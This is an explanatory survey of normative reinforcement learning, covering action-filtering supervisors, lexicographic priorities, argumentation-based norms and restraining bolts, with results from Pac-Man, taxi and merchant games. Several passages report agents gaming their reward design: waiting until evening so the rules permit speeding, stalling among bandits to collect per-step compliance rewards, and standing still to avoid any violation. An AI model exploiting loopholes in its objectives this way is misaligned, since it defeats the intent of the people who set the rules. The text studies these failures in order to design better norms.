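The paper's experiments compare training and filtering. The agents trained for 9000 games in the miniature maze and 300 in the full maze. Each row gives the results of 1000 test games.

| Maze | Trained on | Filter during tests | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature | score only | no | 68.5% | 441.7 | 851 |
| Miniature | score only | yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
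| Miniature | score and norms | no | 82.0% | 433.7 | 142 |
| Miniature | score and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 1 |
| Full | score only | no | 90.8% | 1545.9 | 1669 |
| Full | score only | yes | 91.1% | 1216.4 | 43 |
| Full | score and norms | no | 91.9% | 1228.4 | 34 |
| Full | score and norms | yes | 90.4% | 1204.5 | 21 |

In the miniature maze, scalarisation and lexicographic selection produced the same policy and results. Training on the norms cut the number of eaten ghosts to a sixth, but Pac-Man still ate 142. The filter reduced that to 1. It can only prevent a violation where a compliant move exists, so Pac-Man could have avoided nearly all of those 142 violations. The agent's Q-values were wrong in those states. The remaining violation was another accident in which Pac-Man and a ghost reached a power pellet together.

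The filter also stopped hurting the agent's play. The norm-guided agent won slightly more often with the filter than without it. This makes sense because the agent's plans seldom depend on a move the filter will remove.

The full maze has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent estimates them from a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step. Norm-guided training alone did about as well as the filter alone, and the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts eaten could easily be chance. The drop to 21 with both is less likely to be chance. Under the filter, Pac-Man eats nearly all of its ghosts in traps, so training seems to have taught it to avoid about half of the traps.

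These figures for the full maze come from scalarisation, because the priority rule failed there. Under that rule, Pac-Man stood still in its starting position, where it could not violate any norms. Estimated values are hardly ever exactly equal, so the norms usually decide the action and the score has no effect.

Neufeld also tested a permission. When the rules allowed Pac-Man to eat the ghost in the miniature maze, the norm-guided agent's results were identical to the ordinary agent's. In the full maze, Neufeld permitted eating only the blue ghost, but the agent still avoided both the blue and the orange ghost because its features did not include colour. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1000 games.

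### Neural networks and a margin of tolerance

One way to keep Pac-Man from freezing is to let the agent treat nearly equal values as equal. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses a method by Skalse and colleagues that keeps every action whose Q-value is within a tolerance τ of the best. The agent still puts the norms first, but it no longer rules out an action because its Q_N is slightly lower.

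The method also changes how the agent learns Q_x. When the agent estimates the value of the next state, it now assumes that it will take the best action the norms leave available. This would give the path in the park its correct value of 4.8.

Schiehl trained some agents that store their Q-values in a table and others that estimate them with a neural network, which takes a map of the maze as input. The figures for the miniature maze are averages over five copies of each agent. Each copy trained for 19,000 games and played 1,000 test games.

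| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten | Time to train and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, score only | 81.8% | 525.7 | 586 | 4 minutes |
| Table, norms first | 95.5% | 556.0 | 37 | 16 minutes |
| Network, score only | 94.5% | 734.6 | 993 | 40 minutes |
| Network, norms first | 95.0% | 545.5 | 1.2 | 7.8 hours |

Four of the five norm-following networks ate no ghosts, and the fifth ate six. The best one won all its games and averaged 597.05 points out of the 599 possible without eating the ghost.

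Among the tabular agents, the one that put norms first won more games than the one trained only to maximize points. Schiehl attributes this to the penalty, which teaches Pac-Man to avoid ghosts altogether. That is plausible, but the two agents also had different discount factors (0.99 and 0.8), which confounds the comparison because giving later rewards more weight also favors staying alive.

The method failed in the full maze. After 9000 training games, the network trained to follow norms won 3 per cent of its test games and ate 1188 ghosts in 1000 games, while the network trained without norms ate 1080. Its violations increased as training went on.

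Most of this failure probably has little to do with norms, because the network trained only on the score won 17.1 per cent of its games. Another such network reached 68.2 per cent after 54,000 games, well below the 90 per cent that Neufeld's agent reached with a few hand-picked features and 300 games. Schiehl suspects the network's design and settings, which would have taken too many resources to explore. The tolerance for the norms may also have contributed. It rose from 0.1 to 1 during training, and 1 is the whole penalty for eating a ghost, so by the end the priority rule could have allowed that action. But the same setting did no visible harm in the miniature maze.

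### Advisers who argue

So far, one engineer has written all the rules, including the exceptions. But a taxi company and the police may disagree about when a taxi can stop in the road. Alcaraz's architecture, π-NoCCHIO, represents each stakeholder by a set of rules called an avatar. The name refers to Pinocchio, and the normative part builds on an earlier system named after Pinocchio's adviser, Jiminy Cricket. An avatar contains constitutive norms, which turn facts about the situation into arguments, and a list of which arguments attack which others. The norm under discussion is also one of the arguments.

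After each action, a component called the judge examines the state that the agent has reached. For each norm, it does the following:

1. It collects the arguments that each avatar can build from the facts and considers relevant to the norm.
2. It combines them, with all their attacks, into one graph.
3. It works out which arguments stand. An argument with no attackers stands, an argument attacked by a standing one falls, and an argument whose attackers have all fallen stands again. The result is known as the grounded extension.
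4. It returns −1 if the norm stands and the agent has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a taxi has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. The norm F(stop | on_road) prohibits stopping on the road. The company's avatar attacks the norm by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi. The police avatar attacks that argument because there is a parking space nearby. Nothing attacks the parking argument, so it defeats the taxi exception and the prohibition applies. The judge therefore returns −1. If the car park had been full, the exception would have held and the judge would not have penalised the stop.

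Two arguments that attack each other can leave the status of the norm undecided. The judge then applies a ranking of the stakeholders. If the status is still undecided, the judge treats the norm as defeated, which favours the agent.

The judge's output is used to train a Q-function for violations, much as in Neufeld's method, and the agent gives this function priority over the task. Alcaraz also proposes a looser version, δ-lexicographic selection, which allows the same kind of margin as Schiehl's tolerance. With δ = 0.3, the agent in the three-action example keeps both a and c, since −0.2 is within 0.3 of the best value, and then picks c for its higher reward.

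The δ rule differs from setting Neufeld's threshold at −0.3, although both rules pick c here. The threshold is fixed, whereas δ is measured from the best available action. If every action had a Q_N of −0.5 or worse, the threshold rule would allow only the best of them, but the δ rule would still allow any action within δ of the best.

The margin δ applies separately to each decision, and nothing limits the total number of extra violations. An agent with δ = 1 may accept one extra violation at every step, so a designer can't use δ to allow only a single violation over a whole journey.

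### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi must collect a passenger and deliver them to a building within 60 steps. Delivery earns 100 points. Each step deducts 1 point, or half a point if the taxi drives fast. Three norms prohibit driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The taxi can pick up a passenger on the road or at a parking spot, which earns 5 extra points. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes.

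The four versions of the task had these results:

- **Taxi-A**, the basic version: The agent scored 77 points without a violation, and the maximum is 79. It lost 2 points because it could not tell exactly when morning would end and its shift would begin, so it took a step back instead of collecting the passenger.
- **Taxi-B**, where steps without a passenger are free and picking one up earns a bonus: The agent reached the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation. It did so by waiting until evening, when the rules count a taxi with a passenger as late and let it speed, which Alcaraz classes as norm avoidance.
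- **Taxi-C**, where the ban on speeding has a 10 per cent chance of applying regardless of exceptions, as if a human operator had intervened: The agent complied with these interventions, though Alcaraz gives no figures.
- **Taxi-D**, which has a shortcut across one pavement cell: The strict agent avoided the pavement. The agent with δ = 1 took the shortcut, for a higher reward and one violation.

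The two objectives also conflicted during training in Taxi-B. The agent soon found the passenger on the road and collected the bonus. Its reward fell as it learned that this pick-up was a violation, and recovered only after it discovered the parking spot.

The experiments show that a learner can follow norms whose exceptions are decided by an argument between two parties. They are weak evidence that the approach works better than others, because Alcaraz compared only the strict and the tolerant agent, and judged each by watching one run of its final policy. The argument graphs also had at most four arguments per norm. Size may not be the main obstacle, though, since computing the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average.

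### What training costs

Calling a theorem prover after every training step is slow. In Schiehl's miniature maze, adding norms made training take 4.5 times as long for the table-based agent and about 12 times as long for the network. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, avoids most of this delay by running the prover before training starts. A program stores the number of violations for each action under every combination of the basic propositions in the rules. During training, the agent only looks up this number.

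In the merchant game, building this table took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3000 episodes then took 21 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds, so the time saved exceeded the time spent building the table after about 330 episodes. But each additional proposition doubles the number of combinations, and 20 propositions give more than a million. The stored violation counts are also useful when no compliant action exists, because the basic penalty is the same for one violation as for three.

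Changing the norms also takes more work than with the filter, because a norm-guided agent has to train again. In π-NoCCHIO, an operator can switch a norm on or off without retraining, as in Taxi-C, but only if the agent originally trained with that norm and that switch.

The larger loss is the filter's guarantee that the agent takes a compliant action whenever one exists. A trained policy complies only as far as its estimates are right, and these can be far off even in a maze of 15 cells, where Pac-Man ate 142 ghosts. Agents using Schiehl's best networks ate none in 1000 games, but that doesn't rule out a violation in the next game. Neufeld therefore recommends using both methods, with training to keep the agent out of traps and the filter to catch the remaining mistakes.

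The filter also preserves the explanation for each refusal, which is lost in training. A Q-value estimates how many violations to expect, but not which norms they would break. Neufeld suggests rerunning the supervisor on the state where something went wrong, and Alcaraz suggests reconnecting the avatars after an accident. Either check can identify which norm the agent broke, but not why the agent had learned to prefer that action.

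## Penalising violations that unfold over time

The supervisor checks each step separately, whether it filters actions or supplies penalties during training. This works for a ban on eating ghosts, but not for a duty to reach the market before sunset. No single step breaks that duty, and once the sun has set, removing actions can't prevent the violation. To train an agent on such duties, the training setup has to track which ones the agent has yet to fulfil and penalise it when it fails one.

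### Triggers and deadlines

Many duties have a trigger b, a requirement a and a deadline d. Researchers distinguish three kinds of obligation:

- A **punctual** obligation is the ordinary O(a | b), which applies moment by moment, like the duty to wear a helmet while cycling.
- A **maintenance** obligation starts when b occurs and requires a at every step until d. For example, passengers must keep their seat belts fastened from take-off until the sign goes out.
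- An **achievement** obligation also starts when b occurs, but requires a only once before d. A tenant who has signed a lease must pay the deposit before moving in.

In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) also classify deadlines by whether missing them brings a sanction and whether the duty persists afterwards. For example, a tenant must still pay rent after the due date, but the duty to deliver a birthday cake ends once the birthday has passed. In *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* (2007), the same researchers point out that the obvious formula for a deadline, "a must happen before d", doesn't specify what happens after d.

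### What a temporal formula can express

Linear temporal logic is the natural language for such duties, but researchers have disagreed about whether it can express norms at all. Guido Governatori argued in 2015 that it cannot, and *Expressibility of norms in temporal logic* (2016) is a reply to his argument. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, split the question in two. They prove that no formula can mean "p is obligatory when q" and also be true of exactly those courses of events that comply with the obligation. The proof is by contradiction:

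1. Suppose that there is such a formula, and call it Ob. Take a course of events that complies with the obligation. Ob is true of it.
2. The negation of Ob must mean that p is not obligatory when q, which is a permission.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so every course of events complies with it, including the one from step 1. The negation of Ob is therefore true of that course as well.
4. Ob and its negation are now both true of the same course of events, which is impossible.

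Compliance differs from truth in that an agent's behaviour can comply with both a duty and the absence of that duty, whereas a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

A formula can still describe the courses of events that comply with a norm. Neufeld and colleagues call such a formula a compliance specification. For the conditional obligation O(p | q), it is □(q → p), which means that p holds at every step where q holds.

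Compliance specifications work for many sets of norms, including some with exceptions, but they fail to capture contrary-to-duty obligations. In the gentle-murder example, a formula for full compliance with both duties reduces to □¬murder, because somebody who never murders cannot murder roughly. A more lenient formula reduces to □(murder → gentle), which permits murder as long as it is gentle.

Neufeld and colleagues show how this affects an agent in the Travelling Merchant, the game in which the supervisor limited tree felling. The merchant starts at home and crosses a forest to a market. It earns points for extracting wood from trees and ore from rocks, and more for delivering them. Bandits attack it in dangerous areas. It can fight, hand over its cargo or try to escape, but escape always fails in these tests. It cannot step back to the cell it just left. Without norms, the trained merchant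 takes the route with the most resources and fights its way through two dangerous areas.

The "pacifist" norms forbid the merchant to enter dangerous areas and oblige it to hand over its cargo if it is in one. Every route to the market passes through at least one such area. Neufeld and colleagues worked out by hand what the formulas allow. Under full compliance, the merchant can never get away from its home. Under the lenient formula, its best route goes through both dangerous areas, although it could avoid the second. With the supervisor, the merchant behaved as intended, giving up its cargo in the area it could not avoid and staying out of the other.

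### The restraining bolt

The two duties still count separately if each has its own formula and reward. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues introduced restraining bolts for this in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), naming them after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt is a set of LTLf formulas φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each paired with a reward r₁, r₂ and so on. When the events so far satisfy a formula, the agent receives the matching reward in addition to its ordinary reward.

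Such a reward depends on the past, which an MDP's state does not record. De Giacomo and colleagues add the missing information as follows:

1. A program translates each formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states. At every step it reads which propositions are true and moves to its next state. It is in a final state exactly when the events so far satisfy the formula.
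2. The current states of the automata become part of the MDP's state, which changes from s to (q₁, …, q_m, s).
3. The agent receives R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, where the sum covers every automaton that is now in a final state.

In this extended MDP, the reward again depends only on the current state and what happens next, so ordinary Q-learning works. The automaton records only as much of the past as is required to evaluate the formula. For the duty to go shopping when your spouse asks, it needs just two states, one for when there is an unmet request and one for when there is not. Without this information, an agent in the kitchen could not learn to go out when there is an unmet request and stay otherwise.

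The agent doesn't need access to the propositions in the formulas. In one of the paper's examples, a robot serves guests at a cocktail party. It has data on where people and snacks are, but not on the guests' identities, their ages or what they have already received. The bolt has separate sensors for these facts. Its formula requires the robot to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. The robot receives only the automaton's state and the reward from the bolt. In a simulation with two guests, it learned to follow the rule after about a minute.

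De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy in this way, but the proof requires that the hidden facts do not help predict what happens next once the agent's state and the automaton's state are known. This is plausible at the party because the guests have fixed seats. If they changed seats between episodes, the robot could not tell a minor from an adult, even with the automaton's state.

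The bolt is also easy to move from one agent to another. De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to two agents playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and required them to clear the columns from left to right. The agent that could also shoot at the bricks trained for five minutes and the other for an hour, and both learned the rule. The experimenters chose these time limits to ensure that training always found a compliant policy, so the results don't measure how often training fails. They state that the bolt does not guarantee compliance, even after training.

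### Why rewarding compliance misfires

The formulas in these examples describe tasks. Once the agent satisfies the formula, the episode ends and the reward stops. But a conditional norm such as □(b → a) is satisfied at every step as long as b never holds, so the agent keeps earning the reward for a norm that never applies. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of the rule that cars must stop when there are pedestrians at a crossing. A self-driving car would earn the reward on every empty street, and might learn to put off reaching its destination.

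Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, work through a small case in which no reward has the right effect. The merchant is in a dangerous area, and there is one rock and one tree on the way to the market. It earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for delivering it. The norm forbids extracting wood, and the merchant earns r at every step where it has not violated the norm. The discount factor is 0.9. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

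- **Obey:** The merchant fights its way out, takes only the ore and delivers it ten steps later.
- **Ignore:** The merchant takes the wood as well, and loses r once, at the tree.
- **Stall:** The merchant stays where it is and makes 15 futile attempts to escape, until its injuries cost it 50 points.

The wood is worth 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, so obeying the norm is better than ignoring it only if r is above 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103.1. But stalling earns r five more times than obeying does, so obeying is better than stalling only if r is below about 60. No value of r meets both conditions. If r is 110, for example, the merchant does better without the wood, but its best policy is to stand among the bandits.

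A lower discount factor would help in this case. If γ is 0.8, any r between about 76 and 123 makes obeying the best of the three. But designers usually choose the discount factor to suit the task and may not be free to change it.

Suppose instead that the merchant earns nothing for compliance and loses r for each violation. Stalling then only loses the merchant 50 points, so obeying is better than stalling for any r. Obeying is also better than ignoring if r is above 103.1, and r no longer has an upper limit.

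### Normative restraining bolts

A normative restraining bolt therefore consists of violation specifications, each paired with a penalty. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose breach necessarily brings a sanction. The table gives the formula for each kind of norm, where x U y means that y holds at some point and x holds at every step before it.

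| Norm | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation | ◇(b ∧ ¬a) | At some point, b holds and a does not. |
| Maintenance obligation | ◇(b ∧ (¬d U ¬a)) | After b, a fails before the deadline has passed. |
| Achievement obligation | ◇(b ∧ (¬a U d)) | After b, the deadline arrives and a has not happened. |
| Permission of a under b and c, as an exception to a ban on a under b | ◇(a ∧ b ∧ c) | At some point, the agent makes use of the exception. |

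Under the formulas, a maintenance obligation still applies at the deadline step, but an achievement obligation must be met before that step.

The agent's reward becomes:

R′(q₁, …, q_N, s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ, summed over every norm i whose automaton reaches a final state at this step

A permission enters the sum with the opposite sign. If the ban on extracting wood has a penalty of 100, the exception for a merchant who carries no wood has a reward of 100, and the two cancel out. The exception must apply only where the ban does. If its formula left out extraction, a merchant with no wood could earn 100 points at every step by standing next to a tree. Unlike the original bolt, the automata also read the agent's actions, so a norm can forbid an action such as extracting wood, not just being in a certain place.

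Once a formula that begins with ◇ is satisfied, it stays satisfied. Without a further change, the agent would keep receiving penalties for its first violation whatever it did, and would have no reason to avoid a second. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to its state just before the violation, because the duty still applies. For example, a passenger who unfastens the seat belt for three steps receives three penalties, and no more once the belt is fastened again.

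### One deadline, step by step

The "early" norm obliges the merchant, once it has been at home, to visit the market before sunset. Its violation specification is:

◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown))

The automaton for this formula has three states, which can be named Idle, Pending and Violated. Suppose the merchant leaves home at step 0 and the sun sets at step 20.

1. At step 0 the merchant is at home and the sun is up. The automaton moves from Idle to Pending, and there is no penalty.
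2. While the merchant walks through the forest in daylight, the automaton stays in Pending. There is still no penalty, however slowly the merchant walks.
3. If the merchant reaches the market at step 18, the automaton returns to Idle. The merchant has met its obligation.
4. If the merchant is still on the road at step 20, the automaton moves to Violated. The merchant loses 50 points, and the automaton resets to Idle.

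Q-learning carries this loss back to earlier steps, discounting it at each step. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 50 at step 20 reduces the value of the slow route by about 6 points at step 0. The rewards at the market are discounted in the same way, so the penalty can still determine which route is better. In the experiment, the merchant took a shorter and less profitable route and arrived before sunset.

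The reset also ends the duty at the deadline. A merchant who is late has no further reason to hurry, unless the engineer adds a contrary-to-duty obligation for that case. As a side effect, a merchant who is at home after dark incurs the penalty again at every step, because the trigger and the missed deadline then coincide.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested the pacifist norms, with a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the cargo during an attack. The merchant surrendered its cargo in the first area and avoided the second, as it had under the supervisor. To get this result, they had to set the game so that the merchant always moved towards the market. Under the "environmentally friendly" norms, which ban extracting wood unless the merchant has none, it cut exactly one tree. Each result comes from one route on one map without chance events, so they show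 that the penalties can produce the right behaviour but give little evidence of how it would hold up in a less predictable setting.

### Ordered bolts

Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties of 5, 120 and 50 by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, compute them instead. They treat each norm as a separate objective in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). Let Rᵢ be 1 at every step where the agent violates norm i, and 0 otherwise. The discounted number of violations that a policy π leads to from state s is:

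Vᵢ(s) = the expected value of R ᵢ now + γ · Rᵢ at the next step + γ² · Rᵢ at the step after that, and so on

The agent learns one Q-function for each norm and one for its task, and sums them with weights rᵢ. A policy is maximally compliant if, from every state, no other policy does better on any norm. The central theorem is that such a policy minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the reward for norm i is −Rᵢ, so maximising its expected total minimises Vᵢ.

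A maximally compliant policy may not exist, since keeping one norm may require breaking another. Neufeld and colleagues prove that one exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms at once. When norms conflict, the designer can rank them in strict order of priority.

Discounting affects what the theorem guarantees. With γ = 0.9, a violation 20 steps from now counts as 0.12 of a violation today, so a policy that commits eight violations at that point would count as more compliant than one that commits a single violation now. The theorem also applies to optimal policies, and an agent with limited training may not have found one.

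To compute the weights, Neufeld and colleagues use convex hull value iteration, which finds every policy that is optimal for some choice of weights. They select the one that complies best, called π*, and solve a linear program:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N, so that π* has a higher weighted value than every other policy found, by at least a small margin ε

In the park robot example, always crossing the lawn has a value of 8 in Loaded and leads to 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3 discounted violations, because the robot crosses on every second step and γ² is 0.25. Always taking the path has a value of 4.8 and leads to no violations. The linear program finds the smallest r that satisfies 4.8 ≥ 8 − (4/3) · r + ε, which is just above 2.4. This is the same threshold as before, but the program can find thresholds for several norms at once.

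The computation takes a lot of time and memory because the number of policies to keep can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the automata multiply the number of states. For one pair of norms on the small merchant map, it took about two and a half hours, and Neufeld and colleagues later reported that it needed up to 256 GB of memory. Value iteration also requires the transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model of the environment, even though the agent afterwards learns without one.

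For the pacifist norms, the computed weights are 2.9 for being in a dangerous area and 67.7 for refusing to hand over the cargo, a little over half of the hand-picked penalties. The merchant behaves as before. The primary duty has a much smaller weight than the follow-up duty because each weight is only as large as needed to outweigh what the merchant gains from a violation. Keeping the cargo is worth a lot, but the merchant gains little by entering a dangerous area if it must surrender its cargo there. In a case study without the duty to surrender the cargo, the ban on entering dangerous areas needed a weight of 57.5.

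Each norm has its own Q-function, so an engineer can switch a norm on or off after training by including or omitting its term. In the test, the merchant was forbidden to extract wood, but after 15 steps it was permitted to if it had no wood. The computed weight was 88.1 for the ban and −88.1 for the exception. The merchant passed the first tree, cut the second and left the others alone. After changing the norms, the engineer may have to solve the linear program again, but does not have to repeat the computationally intensive search for policies. The Q-values still come from training under the original weights, though, so the agent may not follow the best policy for the new norms.

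A further version, from Tulcan's *Built to Behave* (2026), allows for situations that the people who wrote the norms did not foresee. It links the norms to the human values behind them and permits a violation whenever those values justify it.

### Neural networks and Pac-Man

Computing every candidate policy is infeasible in Pac-Man, so Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, search for the penalties by sampling. They train neural networks with two common algorithms: a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the Q-values, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. In both cases, the network's input is 83 features of the game and the current state of each automaton.

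The search tries 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5000 points. For each combination, it trains five policies, plays 1000 games with each and rates the results by a metric that combines the game score with the number of violations. Under this metric, a large gain on a minor norm can outweigh a small loss on a major one. The search uses the ratings to choose the next combination. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a full search at that length takes about 2500 core-hours. Neufeld and colleagues also tried the search in the merchant game, where it found different weights from the exact method, which looks for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same policy.

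The search produced a penalty of 1637 points for the vegan rule, although eating a ghost earns only 200. A penalty slightly above 200 would be enough to make hunting ghosts a net loss of points. With the larger penalty, Pac-Man probably also learns to avoid places where it might eat a ghost by accident.

The maze measures 5 by 18 cells, less than half the area of the usual one, and has 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. The maximum score is 1795, or 995 without eating ghosts. The vegetarian rule here permits eating the blue ghost and forbids eating the orange one. The "hungry" rule is an achievement obligation that requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The figures are averages over 20 trained policies, each playing 10,000 games.

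| Norm | Algorithm | Violations per game, trained without norms | Violations per game, trained with the norm | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DQN | 3.71 | 0.0089 | 93.1% | 868.9 |
| Vegan | PPO | 3.64 | 0.0048 | 89.2% | 838.7 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 1.85 | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1213.7 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 1.82 | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963.1 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.65 | 0.12 | 82.4% | 1438.2 |
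| Hungry | PPO | 0.73 | 0.056 | 83.2% | 1441.5 |

Without norms, Pac-Man ate nearly all of the four ghosts it could eat in a game. With the vegan penalty, it ate about nine ghosts per 1000 games under DQN and five under PPO. It also won more often than the agents trained without norms, which won 84 to 85 per cent of their games and scored about 1490 points.

With PPO's low violation count for the vegetarian rule came a drop in the number of permitted blue ghosts Pac-Man ate, from 1.82 to 0.73 per game. Under DQN, it ate 1.90. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart with the features available. If so, some of its compliance came from avoiding all ghosts.

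The hungry rule is harder to learn because the penalty arrives long after the decision that caused it. When the score reaches 100 and Pac-Man has eaten no ghost, its mistake may have been to ignore a power pellet many steps earlier. Even so, PPO reduced the violations by 92 per cent, and DQN by 81 per cent. Delayed penalties caused more trouble when the network learned from images of the game, and training failed on the rule sets that combined the hungry rule with others.

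Neufeld and colleagues compare their results with those that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported for OFTEN-DEEPRL and for Adam and Eiter's policy fixes.

| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 838.7 | 0.024 | 963.1 |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 868.9 | 0.053 | 1213.7 |
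| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 824.8 | 0.03 | 1139.5 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 792.6 | 0.05 | 899.7 |

The bolts clearly did better on the vegan rule. The result is mixed on the vegetarian rule, where OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than the DQN agent and a higher score than the PPO agent. The bolts also had more training steps, but they need only the formulas and a labelling function that gives the true propositions in each state, while the other two methods need an abstract model of the game and spend time planning at each training step.

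Penalties work much less well when the agent cannot tell which norm applies. In *NormGym* (2026), agents must infer a hidden norm, helped by signals that show when somebody has been sanctioned. Without penalties, two kinds of DQN agent completed their task in 100 and 98.3 per cent of runs on the layout they had trained on. With penalties of 20 for violating the norm and 5 for collisions, they completed it in only 10.7 and 16.0 per cent. The share of runs in which an agent completed the task and complied with the norm rose only from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent for the first kind and from 8.7 to 12.7 per cent for the second. The agents often just waited, as Neufeld's Pac-Man did under strict priority.

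## When every available action violates a norm

A penalty can only teach an agent to comply where compliance is possible. In a normative dilemma, every available action violates at least one norm. Neufeld defines this for a state s as follows:

|viol(s, a)| > 0 for every action a in A(s)

Here viol(s, a) is the set of violations that the agent commits by taking action a in s.

This test covers a single moment, so it can miss a later conflict. Suppose the merchant must reach the market by sunset and avoid dangerous areas, but every road there passes through one. At home in the morning, the merchant faces no dilemma, because waiting another minute breaks neither norm, but by evening it will have broken one of them. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) therefore check whether any policy has a chance of obeying all the norms over the agent's whole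 future. Even a single norm can fail this test. For example, a robot can't keep a house clean at all times if somebody keeps making a mess.

### Where dilemmas come from

An engineer can find some conflicts between norms by reading the rules. For example, one rule might require Pac-Man to eat the orange ghost whenever it is in range, while another forbids him from ever eating a ghost. The engineer can resolve this conflict by ranking the two rules. Defeasible deontic logic does not count such a conflict as a dilemma, because two opposed defeasible rules never both yield an obligation.

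Other dilemmas arise from earlier choices or bad luck. When Pac-Man is trapped in a corridor between two scared ghosts, the only rule involved is the ban on eating ghosts, so there is no second rule to rank it against. Pac-Man may have entered the corridor carelessly, or the ghosts may have happened to turn the wrong way. Neufeld notes that the superiority relation also fails when two norms of different importance conflict only because of the circumstances, since the norms themselves do not contradict each other.

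Better planning can prevent some of these dilemmas, but not all. Norman, Gasparini and Kollingbaum (2018) point out that an agent may lack the resources to comply fully, and that it may break a norm now to avoid a more serious violation later. In both cases, the agent needs a way to compare violations.

### Counting broken rules

The normative supervisor's method is the simplest. When no compliant action exists, it gives each action a "lesser evil" score:

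score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

To compute the score, Neufeld and colleagues add the obligation O(a) to the facts and run the prover again. They ignore the prover's conclusions and read only its log, where rules that forbid a appear as defeated because they conflict with the added fact. Rules whose conditions aren't met don't count. The supervisor keeps the actions with the highest score, and the trained policy chooses among them.

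Suppose the park robot can take only the lawn or the path, and there is a crowd on the path. Two rules apply:

- grass: ⇒O ¬lawn
- crowd: crowded ⇒O ¬path

Taking the lawn applies the crowd rule and defeats the grass rule, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. The path also scores 0. The policy breaks the tie by picking the lawn, which has the higher Q-value.

Suppose the engineer replaces the grass rule with two rules, one against driving on the lawn with the front wheels and one against doing so with the rear wheels. The robot always uses both sets of wheels, so each rule becomes ⇒O ¬lawn, and together they forbid exactly what the old rule did. But the lawn now scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the path scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the verdict changes and the robot drives into the crowd.

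Neufeld later replaced the score with a count of violations, one for each obligation O(p) that the prover derives when it cannot derive p. Both wheel rules produce the same obligation, O(¬lawn), so crossing the lawn counts as one violation again. But if the engineer writes the rules with separate propositions, such as "front wheels on grass" and "rear wheels on grass", there are two violations, so the count still depends on how the engineer words the norms. It also treats all norms as equally important, so injuring a pedestrian counts the same as crossing the lawn. Neufeld leaves weighted violations to future work.

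The violation count is also useful in training. An agent that gives the norms strict priority normally finds the actions with the highest Q_N, then chooses among them by Q_x, the value for its task. Neufeld adds a step in between, where the agent keeps only those that commit the fewest violations now.

Neufeld tested this on the merchant with the pacifist norms. Without the extra step, the merchant fought the bandits in the dangerous area it could not avoid, because fighting and surrendering its cargo incurred the same penalty and fighting was more profitable. With the extra step, it surrendered, because surrendering broke one norm and fighting broke two.

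In another test, the map had four dangerous areas. After the first, the merchant could either enter a second and then travel safely, or go round it and be forced through two more. It entered the second area. The supervisor's filter would have blocked that move because a compliant one was available, and so would have caused an extra violation later.

A weakness of the method is that Q_N counts violating steps, regardless of how many norms each step breaks. An agent would therefore choose to break five norms in one step over one norm in each of two steps. The number of norms broken only matters when two actions have exactly the same Q_N. Such ties are common in a small game but rare when the agent has to estimate its values.

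### A price for each norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm a weight w that represents its importance. They write the norm as a formula of linear temporal logic and translate it into an automaton. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened, and the agent pays w. The total cost of a course of events is:

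cost = Σ γᵗ · w, summed over every norm suspended at every step t

A planning algorithm then finds the policy with the lowest expected cost. After each step, the agent reconsiders which past steps to treat as suspended, given what has happened since.

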